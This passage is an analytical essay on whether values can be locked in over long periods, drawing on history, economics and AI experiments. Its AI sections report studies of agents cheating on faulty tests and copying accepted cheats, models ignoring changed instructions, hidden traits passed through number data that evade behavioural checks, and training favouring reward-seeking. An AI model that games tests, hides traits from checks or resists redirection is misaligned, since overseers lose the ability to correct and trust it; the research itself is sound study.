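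Temporary commitments are too weak to guard against permanent tyranny, but unchangeable ones would preserve their founders' mistakes. A compromise would be to allow changes but make them very slow. For example, a constitution might require three generations in a row to approve the repeal of a basic protection. If each generation independently had a 10% chance of wrongly approving the repeal, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.1%. But each generation brings up the next, so their mistakes would not be independent, and the real risk would be higher.

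## Can values be passed on without drifting?

Even if a ruler never died, lock-in would also require the ruler's values to last. Firms and cities, which Hanson describes as potentially immortal, still change their values. In his Overcoming Bias review, he adds that people's values change within a single lifetime, and that even software "consistently rots". A commenter on the review suggests that firms age because their founders leave, they lose the secrets of their early success, and they grow complacent.

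Hanson also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate module that learning cannot affect. The argument in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's Forethought study does not depend on such a module, because an institution run by an AI could restart the original version of that AI whenever it suspected drift, which no firm or city has ever been able to do with the people who run it.

Software is Hanson's best example against this reply, because it rots even though people can restore old versions. It rots mainly because the world around it changes. A computer game from 1985 still plays exactly as it did if a modern machine imitates the old one, but a tax program from 1985 would calculate the wrong tax. Restoring the original tax program would not fix this. Somebody has to update it, and any update could change what it does.

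An institution that keeps learning therefore has to apply old values to new situations. It will probably also want to replace its AI systems with better designs. The new systems would have to acquire their values through training, because nobody could directly copy the old systems' values into them.

### What has lasted in human history

Many things have lasted for centuries, but a text, a label or a practice can survive without the values that once went with it.

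How long a constitution lasts is a poor guide to how long a country's values last. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimate that a typical national constitution since 1789 has lasted only about 19 years. But a country can replace its constitution and keep its values. France's 1958 constitution reaffirmed the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, just as the previous one had. A constitution can also survive while its meaning changes. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that the guarantee of equal protection allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 that the same words forbade it in schools.

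Confucianism is a label, and a label can survive while the values it refers to change. A Happier World, a video series based on MacAskill's book, calls Confucianism's popularity a great example of value lock-in. The Qin dynasty, which conquered China in 221 BC, suppressed every school of thought that competed with its own harsh Legalism, but the dynasty fell after 15 years. Later dynasties embraced Confucianism until 1912, and it is reviving today even though the communists suppressed it after 1949.

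The Confucian label lasted two thousand years, but the doctrine changed a lot in that time. In the twelfth century, for example, Zhu Xi reworked it into a theory of the whole universe, partly in response to Buddhism. Some of its values, such as obedience to parents and rulers, seem to have lasted. One likely reason is that for much of this time people had to pass examinations on the Confucian classics to become officials, so ambitious families taught the classics to their sons. This way of passing on values depended on the state, and it ended when the examinations were abolished in 1905.

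Economists have tried to measure more directly how well practices and values persist. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn studied the plough in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, so societies that used ploughs tended to give men the work in the fields and women the work at home. The economists found that in places whose people descend from plough users, fewer women have jobs today and people are more likely to agree that men should have priority when jobs are scarce. An attitude that ploughing by hand encouraged may have outlasted the practice, which has mostly gone.

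Morgan Kelly questioned the statistics behind this kind of research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in many ways, so a hundred neighbouring districts do not provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Kelly replaced the historical causes in more than two dozen published studies with randomly generated patterns in which nearby places were similar, and these often explained the modern data just as well. The criticism applies less to Alesina and colleagues, because they found similar differences among children of immigrants who grew up in the same country. But the parents' home countries also tend to resemble their neighbours, so the problem does not disappear.

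Even a real effect of this kind would not show that values stay fixed. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another think men should have priority for jobs, and a century later the figures are 30% and 10%. The 20-point gap between the countries has persisted, but support for the view has fallen by at least half in both. Persistence studies measure such gaps, whereas lock-in requires the values themselves to stay much the same.

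The evidence on dictators also conflicts less than it appears to, because Caplan, who stresses succession, is concerned with what a party believes, and Sandberg with how long a ruler stays in power. Sandberg's figure, that ending ageing would extend dictators' rule by four years on average, is consistent with one in ten ruling for another forty years and the rest gaining nothing. Stalin and Mao both held power until they died, so death may have removed the very rulers who were best at preventing every other kind of change.

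We can't learn from this history how well exact copying would preserve values, because every heir, judge and official had to learn the old values afresh and could misunderstand or reject them. The history is more useful as a warning about interpretation, since even people who revered a text have read it in new ways when their circumstances changed.

### Diversity, stability and faithfulness

Researchers can now test AI systems directly, but their experiments measure different things. A group *loses diversity* when its members' values become more alike. An agent's behaviour is *stable* if the agent keeps doing the same kind of thing. An agent is *faithful* if it does what the people who gave it its values intended, even in situations they did not foresee.

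The American charity now called the March of Dimes illustrates the difference between stable behaviour and faithfulness to an aim. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and it turned to birth defects after a vaccine had nearly eliminated polio in the United States. Its behaviour changed, but it may well have stayed faithful to a deeper aim of protecting children. If it had gone on funding polio wards with no patients, its behaviour would have been stable but probably not faithful. If all its staff had come to care only about raising money, their values would have become less diverse and they would also have abandoned the founder's aim.

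Global value lock-in can happen without faithfulness, because the values that last may be ones nobody intended. People who want to lock in *good* values also need faithfulness, so their task is harder than the word "lock-in" suggests.

### When people and chatbots learn from each other

Values could become more alike without anyone planning it. People ask chatbots for advice, and developers train the next chatbots partly on what people say. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this feedback could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs.

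In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making measurements, which are imperfect but right on average. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. But people treat the announcement as independent evidence, even though it partly repeats what they told the AI. They therefore count their own estimates twice, and the AI uses the resulting estimates in its next announcement.

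Let *N* be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting another's opinion as much as one's own. The group is certain to miss the truth if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

An opinion's weight is multiplied by this product each time it travels from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is 1. If people double their trust in the AI, the product becomes 2, and after ten round trips old opinions count about a thousand times as much. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they can't correct the early mistakes. If the product is below 1, old opinions lose weight on every round trip and everyone eventually finds the truth.

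A hundred people and modest trust are enough to cross the threshold, but the model assumes that people never notice the AI is repeating them. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model leaves out forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking. It is also about questions with a right answer, so it applies to values only if people have some independent evidence about them, such as seeing how a policy affects their neighbours.

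Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority on a controversial topic, such as whether population decline is good. The authority knew only what the 100 believed. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. On one, the average opinion moved from near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale to around 0.9 over 200 rounds. So the group lost diversity because its members' beliefs were not stable. But the simulated people had instructions to trust the authority, and real people might be more stubborn.

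For evidence about real people, the researchers used a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the users' messages were on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

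They call this early evidence, which seems right. Something else could have changed on the same dates, and people who raise fewer topics with a chatbot have not necessarily changed their values. The mixed results suggest that chatbots can help some people explore new ideas.

A supply of outside material may stop a loss of diversity, but not reverse it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes small language models that learned from Darwin's writing, with each later generation training on text from the one before. After six generations, the models' coverage of rare words had fallen to 4% of its original level. When 30% of the training text was fresh human writing, coverage settled at 41%. The experiment suggests why a society that wants to stay open needs people who form their opinions independently of AI, though it tested rare words rather than values.

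### Keeping to a goal

Other researchers have tested whether a single AI agent sticks to its goal. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which four language models were each put in charge of a simulated investment fund. Their standing instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. During the simulation, news articles and emails from investors put pressure on them to pursue the opposite goal, but contained no order to change.

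The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. An agent that put 80% of its money into the right shares without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. Models given a simple instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while those given the goal of cutting emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A firm reminder that this was their only goal greatly reduced the drift.

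A harder test required the agents to pursue profits temporarily so that they could cut emissions later, and to notice when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell all the ones it already had. To stay faithful to its original goal in this test, an agent had to change its behaviour completely.

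Arike and colleagues think the agents drifted mainly because they imitated their own earlier actions. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so forgetting a distant instruction cannot fully explain it. The evidence for imitation is only suggestive, since most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. If the imitation explanation is right, temporary measures could be especially dangerous to an institution's values. A government of AI systems that spent a century gaining power to protect freedom might have only examples of gaining power to imitate.

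*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift under pressure. The older GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did drift. But when a newer model took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, it often continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted doing so across versions of the test.

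In another version, the researchers changed the standing instructions halfway through, from maximising profits to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, so their behaviour was stable but no longer followed their instructions. A dictator might like AI systems that ignored later attempts to redirect them, but the drafters of a constitution that allowed amendments would not.

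Faithfulness can also be undesirable. Menon and colleagues simulated an emergency room and instructed agents to see insured patients before uninsured ones. The agents then came under pressure to treat the sickest first, both from deaths among critically ill patients and from administrators' messages. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions, so they scored well on a test that a kinder agent would have failed.

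AI agents sometimes fail suddenly on very long tasks. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, models that ran a simulated vending-machine business made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it lost track of the situation and rarely recovered. Running out of memory did not seem to be the cause. *The Horizon Gap* also warns that agents may lose safety rules when they summarise their records to save space, because a rule that has not mattered lately looks irrelevant to the task. This is a particular problem for a floor of rights, since centuries may pass before anyone wants to break a ban on torture.

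All of these tests concern goals that an agent received in its instructions, not values it acquired in training. They are also far shorter than any lock-in would be. The investment tests covered about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a novel. The tests show that current agents can drift and that better models drift less under the same pressure, but not whether drift would ever stop completely.

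### Handing values to new models

An institution that replaced its AI systems would have to train the new ones to have the same values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when small language models acquire their opinions. At many points during training, they asked the models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, and recorded whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

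The models' opinions formed early in the stage when they learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, and they depended heavily on which examples were used. One model became much more neutral on immigration after training on real conversations with ChatGPT, and more supportive after training on a set of artificial examples. In the next stage, the models learned from pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. This usually changed their opinions less, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets tend to express similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs whose answers expressed different values, this stage could change the models' opinions too.

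So values can survive further training that has little to do with them, but may not survive training that pushes against them. When a value is learned may also matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further training quickly erases behaviour learned late in a model's development, while behaviour from the long first stage of training is much more robust. A founder who wanted values to last would therefore do better to include them from the start than add them at the end. However, all these experiments measured what models said or did in tests, and an opinion about immigration is much simpler than a constitution.

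Models can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was more likely to answer "cat" than it had been before the training.

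Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. LoRA is a training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. In their experiments, students picked up the trait only when this addition was neither too small nor too large, and the effect disappeared when the whole model was retrained instead. The standing instructions also mattered. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none.

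One handover is weak evidence of what will happen over many. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls and passed the preference down through ten generations of students, using only numbers. Before any owl training, the original model never mentioned owls when answering questions about choosing an animal. The trained teachers mentioned them in every answer, the first generation of students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%.

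By the end, the share of answers mentioning owls was falling by about 7% per generation. At that pace, it would drop below 1% after another 43 generations. Passing on a value this way is much less reliable than copying a file, which loses nothing. But a flaw that nobody knows about can survive surprisingly well, because anyone reading the training data would find only numbers.

The trait could also be present when the students' behaviour gave no sign of it. Without their usual standing instructions, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' had. When Vo and colleagues added a student's difference to the original model, it began to mention owls even without the instructions. An institution that checked only its AI systems' behaviour might therefore conclude that it had removed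 a disloyal tendency when it had only tested for it in the wrong setting. The researchers relied on comparisons with the teachers, or on knowing what to look for, to find the trait.

These results come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. Each student began as a copy of the same original model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model, though data on a broad enough range of subjects can carry traits between different models. Replacing old systems with an entirely new design might therefore remove some hidden flaws, but it would also give up the simplest way of keeping the intended values.

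A hidden trait can change when it passes from a teacher model to a student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference for something similar to the teacher's favourite. In an attempt to lock in values, a near miss like this might be harder to catch than a complete failure, because a new system that valued obedience instead of loyalty could pass most tests. Students can also acquire traits without any text from the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students learned only from the scores that a judge model gave their work, and they acquired the judge's hidden trait in some settings but not others. An institution that used its old AI systems to grade new ones could pass on hidden traits in the same way.

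### When copies learn from one another

Several of the checks that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose rely on AI systems that watch and outvote one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how such systems influence each other. Each agent had to write a program to pass a set of tests. One test was faulty, so a correct program would fail it, and the instructions forbade tricks to get around it. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the fault.

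Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a shared record of their colleagues' work. When the record showed that a colleague had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

On these figures, a majority vote could quickly lose its value. If 21 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, a majority would cheat about one time in 28 million. If all 21 had seen the same cheat accepted, and each then had a 94% chance of cheating, a majority would almost always cheat and outvote any honest agent.

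Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. Among agents that saw a warning, 20% cheated when the record did not show whether the earlier cheat had succeeded, compared with 82% when it showed that the system had accepted the cheat.

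In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Nobody retrained the agents during Vaid's experiments, so the results do not show that their underlying values changed. The agents may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, or copied a method that worked. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all used one kind of programming task. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a colleague's accepted cheat. So copies do not necessarily corrupt one another, but an institution could not assume that its own copies were immune just because each behaved well alone.

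One result supports using resets. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the reset removed most of the bad influence. But the fresh agent also lost everything its predecessor knew but had not written down. An institution that restarts its AI systems has to decide what each new copy will read, and the records from which a copy could learn the most about the world are also the most likely to contain its predecessors' bad examples.

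## Do good values lose in competition?

Even a group whose values never drifted could lose to rivals with different values. AI systems might preserve its founders' compassion perfectly for a million years, but this would achieve little if compassion took many resources and groups without it grew faster.

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that advanced AI will make human workers hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every job, but that human values could still do well. He gives the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children, so that the guard's work serves the parents' values. AI systems could do all the trading, inventing and fighting for people in the same way. Good values would then lose only if pursuing them put those AI systems at a disadvantage.

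### Copying a rival's strategy

The main reason for optimism is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the claim that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use, and so have no inherent disadvantage. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states it for a contest between people and AI systems that do not share their values. A group of people could match anything an AI with similar resources might do to influence the long-run future with something analogous, and would gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning power they can later use for whatever they decide they want. A group that starts with 60% of the world's resources could therefore expect to have about 60% of the influence in the end.

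The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, because an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof works because both players have the same moves available and one player's win is the other's loss, conditions that may not hold in a contest over the future.

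One problem is that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argues that people make mistakes about how to achieve their own goals, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano replies that people could give their AI broad instructions, such as to make money and keep them in control of it, and leave the planning to the AI. This would work only if their AI were as capable as their rivals'. Christiano also worries that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

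Another problem is that both sides can lose. A game from an online discussion of the assumption shows how this can favour the more ruthless side. Players A and B are equally strong. Each values its own victory at 3 and mutual destruction at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's at 0. A moves first and can press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both players. If A passes, B has the same choice. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

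B would press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing (0.6 × 2), and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. A has the same moves as B but gives up all its power because it values B's victory two-thirds as much as its own. If A had expected B's rule to be worthless, it would have pressed the button.

### Competing first and spending later

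Carl Shulman made an early version of the same argument, in which a civilisation settles space first and uses the territory later. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with happy people, while the "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians would put off creating happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies.

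Planning to create happy lives later would hardly slow down space colonizers. A self-copying probe would need an AI and enormous databases anyway, so an instruction to create those lives might take up a billionth of its storage. Shulman suggests that this might slow the probe by only a trillionth, which would put it a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of ten billion light years. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would make more difference. Even a trillionth would eventually decide an endless race, but this race is finite because the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach.

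The timing of the spending matters because small differences compound. Suppose, for illustration, that two groups start with equal resources and earn the same return on whatever they reinvest. One spends 1% of its resources each period on things it values, such as art and care for the sick. The other reinvests everything. After 500 periods, the first group's size relative to its rival is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

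If the first group had also reinvested everything, the two groups would still be equal. With a return of 2% per period, each would have grown nearly 20,000-fold. A group that started with one unit and spent 1% each period would have spent about 133 units and have about 131 left, while a patient group that reinvested everything would have nearly 20,000 units to spend.

Patience has a moral downside, however, because everyone alive during those 500 periods would go without the art and the care. People who believe they have strong duties to those alive now can't simply postpone those duties. Christiano accepts that people who care less than average about the long term will have less influence over it, but considers this a one-time loss. Dai replies that a one-time loss could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value, if on reflection we would wish we had cared more about the long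 term.

### The cost of loyal successors

Competing first and spending later works only if whoever does the spending still has the original values. An essay on the forum LessWrong argues that this gives an advantage to groups that don't care what their successors value. These groups can switch to a better AI design without first making sure it is loyal, and spread copies of themselves widely without worrying that some will rebel. Many countries founded colonies that later broke away, but some of them became very powerful and spread much of the parent country's culture.

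Complete indifference would not be the best strategy either, because a group whose successors have nothing in common with it has no lasting influence. The essay predicts that competition will favour moderate loyalty, and less loyalty where new territory or technology rewards speed. It gives at least a 30% probability that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely.

How much this matters depends on what share of its resources a group uses to keep its successors loyal and how long the competition lasts. Suppose a careful group spends 0.1% of its resources each period on checking its successors. It would be 61% as large as a careless rival after 500 periods, but only 0.7% as large after 5,000. If it skipped the checks and had a 0.1% chance of losing its values each period, its chance of still having them would fall at the same rate, to 61% after 500 periods and 0.7% after 5,000.

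Exact copies keep their values more reliably than newly trained designs do, so the competitive disadvantage of ensuring loyalty should be largest while technology is changing quickly and much smaller once technology is mature. Shulman's argument is therefore stronger for a race between finished probe designs than for the decades of invention before the probes launch.

### Races that leave everyone worse off

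Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition could harm good values. In some races, such as an arms race, every competitor ends up worse off than necessary. All would prefer a truce, so they can solve the problem by coordinating if they can trust one another. In other cases, competition favors a rival that does not want a truce.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes how a race to settle space could waste resources. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in their values, that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, and that expansion continues for a long time. The settlers at the front will then be those who do whatever it takes to stay there. They use each system's resources to launch "seeds" towards the next, and on average only one seed from each system survives to found a new colony. Colonists who fall behind rush to catch up instead of building lasting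 civilisations.

Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The settlers would use up resources that support rapid growth but might ignore those that take a long time to exploit, such as most of a star's light. Slower settlers with other values could perhaps use what remained. Hanson allows for later waves of settlers but does not model them in detail.

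An invented example shows why civilisations might join a race they would all rather avoid. Two civilisations can settle 100 galaxies. If both go slowly, each gets 50 galaxies with 90% of their resources left, worth 45 intact galaxies. If both race, each gets 50 with only 60% of their resources left, worth 30. If only one races, it gets 90 galaxies, worth 54, and the other gets ten, worth 9. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. A treaty that fixed each side's share in advance would remove the reason to race.

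*Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) argues that space colonists' behaviour will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The method of travel also matters. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make many short hops, so selection acts on them over many generations. Settlers who sent probes straight to distant galaxies would go through few generations and use limited resources. But the long-range plan in *Space races* was not designed for maximum speed, so competition might push civilisations towards more wasteful methods.

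### Rivals that value growth itself

Hanson's race could also change what the settlers want, because those who enjoyed being at the frontier for its own sake would leave more descendants there. So even if the civilisations that began the race regretted the waste, their descendants at the frontier might not.

Carlsmith considers a rival that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible the hardest case for the strategy-stealing assumption. Such a rival would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Good agents could not copy this without destroying what they hoped to use, and they could not persuade the rival to stop, because it would be getting what it wanted. An AI that wants paperclips, by contrast, has a reason not to burn galaxies it could turn into paperclips, so it might accept a truce with people who want happy lives.

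Few rivals would be this uncooperative. In the example of the 100 galaxies, a rival that only wanted to own as many as possible would get 50 under a truce and 50 in a race, so it would lose nothing by agreeing to go slowly. Only a rival that valued the speed or the burning itself would refuse. Carlsmith admits it is a little unfair to pick out the values that cause the most trouble. But he thinks competition could gradually push values in that direction, as agents come to treat power and growth as ends in themselves.

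A growth-maximiser would not necessarily win everywhere either. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and that competition can run in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Other disadvantages

Good agents might refuse to lie, steal or break promises, even when rivals gain by doing so. This is a smaller handicap when competitors meet repeatedly, because they tend to avoid known cheats. It matters more when a single betrayal could win everything, since the victim couldn't retaliate. Bad agents can also have taboos that put them at a disadvantage, such as a religious tyranny forbidding useful research that a liberal society would allow.

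Some effective methods may be so harmful that good agents would defeat their own purpose by using them. If forced labour by conscious AI systems turned out to be the fastest way to grow, a group that opposed suffering would have to cause enormous suffering to use it, even if the group planned to make up for it later. Carlsmith argues that the success of liberal countries against dictatorships, which people sometimes cite in response, is weak evidence about which political systems would win in the long run, because it covers only about a century and few of the possible systems.

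People with good values may also have to protect humans, who are fragile and need air, food and a stable climate. Providing these should take only a trivial share of the resources of a civilisation in space, since Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Blackmail is a greater danger, because a rival that cared about nobody could threaten to poison Earth's atmosphere, and the humans' protectors might have nothing comparable to threaten in return.

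Persuasion could favour bad values if they are easier to spread. Simple aims also have an advantage, because it is easier to train an AI to increase profits than to make people's lives go well, and easier to tell whether it has succeeded. Better alignment methods could remove much of this advantage. Carlsmith stresses that they would not help where good values are at a disadvantage because of their content, for example because they forbid exploiting anyone.

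Finally, thoughtless agents may move faster than careful ones. While one group debates whether its probes could cause suffering, another may already have launched its own. The second group might regret launching if it ever considered the question, but it could already own the galaxies by then.

Competition can also reward good behaviour. An audience member at Carlsmith's talk pointed out that companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever has money. If unconscious AI systems owned nearly everything, they could run a thriving economy by making staples and paperclips for one another, and nobody would benefit.

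### Territory that rivals cannot take

Good values could survive many of these disadvantages if technology favoured defence. Suppose that every star system has an owner after 50 periods. The group that spends 1% each period is then about 61% as large as its rival and holds 38% of all territory. If nobody can take territory from anyone else, it can keep that 38% however much it spends afterwards. An early end to expansion helps impatient groups most, because their share shrinks as expansion continues. If expansion lasted 500 periods instead, this group would be left with less than 1%.

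A smaller group would need a larger defensive advantage. A group 0.7% of its rival's size could survive an all-out attack only if taking territory required at least 150 times as many resources as holding it. For a group 61% of its rival's size, a ratio of about 1.7 would be enough.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence will have the advantage in space, and concludes that doing nothing about growth-maximisers would lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation. But they add that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, so their owners might have to choose between efficiency and safety. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare.

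Defence would also be useless against a weapon that destroyed territory instead of capturing it. The worst candidate is *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state. It would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter thinks there is about a 40% chance that someone in our universe could trigger it. If so, even a tiny group could ruin the future, and safety would require policing everywhere.

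Even a perfect defence would protect cruel groups as well as kind ones, and it would not stop a group's own successors from abandoning its values.

### Selection in AI training

Researchers can already study how selection spreads traits in AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the different training pressures that make traits more or less common, including traits nobody intended to teach. The researchers confirmed the framework in experiments with several models and training methods.

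The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking, which means working out what earns reward and doing it. In an invented example, training has 1,000 rounds, and each round makes any successful strategy 1% more common relative to unsuccessful ones. Each kind of task has a habit that works only on that kind and starts out 10,000 times as common as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking grows in every round. With two kinds of task, each habit grows in half the rounds and still ends up about 70 times as common as reward-seeking. With 100 kinds, each habit grows in only ten rounds, and reward-seeking ends up nearly twice as common as any one habit. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, similarly found that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at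 first.

Real models do not always develop this way. In an earlier experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of an OpenAI model that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Versions with more reinforcement learning more often did what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this effect in Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it.

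Selection in training is only a loose analogy for competition between civilisations. Developers choose what earns reward and can change it when they dislike the results, whereas nobody would set the rules for competing civilisations. Civilisations can also own territory and build weapons, which traits inside a model cannot do. The lesson most likely to carry over is that when conditions vary a lot, a general drive to do whatever succeeds can spread at the expense of more specific commitments. A group with good values could still act as if it had that drive for a while, just as a model could seek reward during training to pursue other goals later.

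### Life in a growth-maximising world

Even if growth-maximisers won, the result might still have some value. Carlsmith argues that they would need intelligence to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit one another. They might also be conscious, if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence. Their world might be varied, like an ecosystem, as different groups found different ways to survive.

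Carlsmith is less hopeful about other goods. Agents that cooperate because it benefits them have no reason to be kind to the weak. He doubts that efficient design is enough to create beauty, as some people think it does in a gazelle, because he does not find missiles very beautiful. Pleasure might not survive either, and a world shaped by unrestrained competition could contain a great deal of suffering. He thinks such competition could plausibly be terrible, so we should not simply let it happen.

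He concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least from growth-maximisers, even though the power to impose them could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how bad the competitive world would be. The LessWrong essay guesses that a future of continuing competition among AI systems would be about 10% as good as one that humans controlled. On that guess, if failing to limit competition led to a worthless future, the attempt would be worthwhile with any chance of success above 10%. If failure led to a tyranny as bad as the human-controlled future was good, the chance of success would have to be above 55%.

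## Would reflection and bargaining lead to good values?

If people managed to limit competition, they could choose their own future, but they might still choose badly. The case for keeping values open assumes that people with enough time and freedom will work out what is good, or at least reach a compromise that gives most of them what they want. How likely this is depends on how much they have to get right.

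### A narrow target

In their Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the future's value may be the product of several factors, such as how people treat digital minds, how many people exist, how happy and free they are, and how much their lives vary. When factors are multiplied, one very low score can remove most of the value. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 out of 1, their average is 0.78 but their product is only 0.02.

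In their toy model, each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With *N* factors, the expected value of the future is 1/2ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five factors. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, or 7% as much.

People could fail on some factors without noticing. For example, philosophers disagree about whether wellbeing consists only of pleasant experiences or also of things such as knowledge and friendship. The disagreement makes little practical difference today, because money, education and health promote both. But a civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between the two theories. It might fill the galaxy with blissful beings who have no complaints but never learn anything or make a friend, which would be close to ideal on the first theory and almost worthless on the second.

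### The case for a single wise ruler

Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to be fully right (1) or worthless (0). If the factors are independent, the expected value is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 1/2, even though each factor's chance of success is the same. In the toy model, where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect correlation raises the expected value from 1/32 to 1/6.

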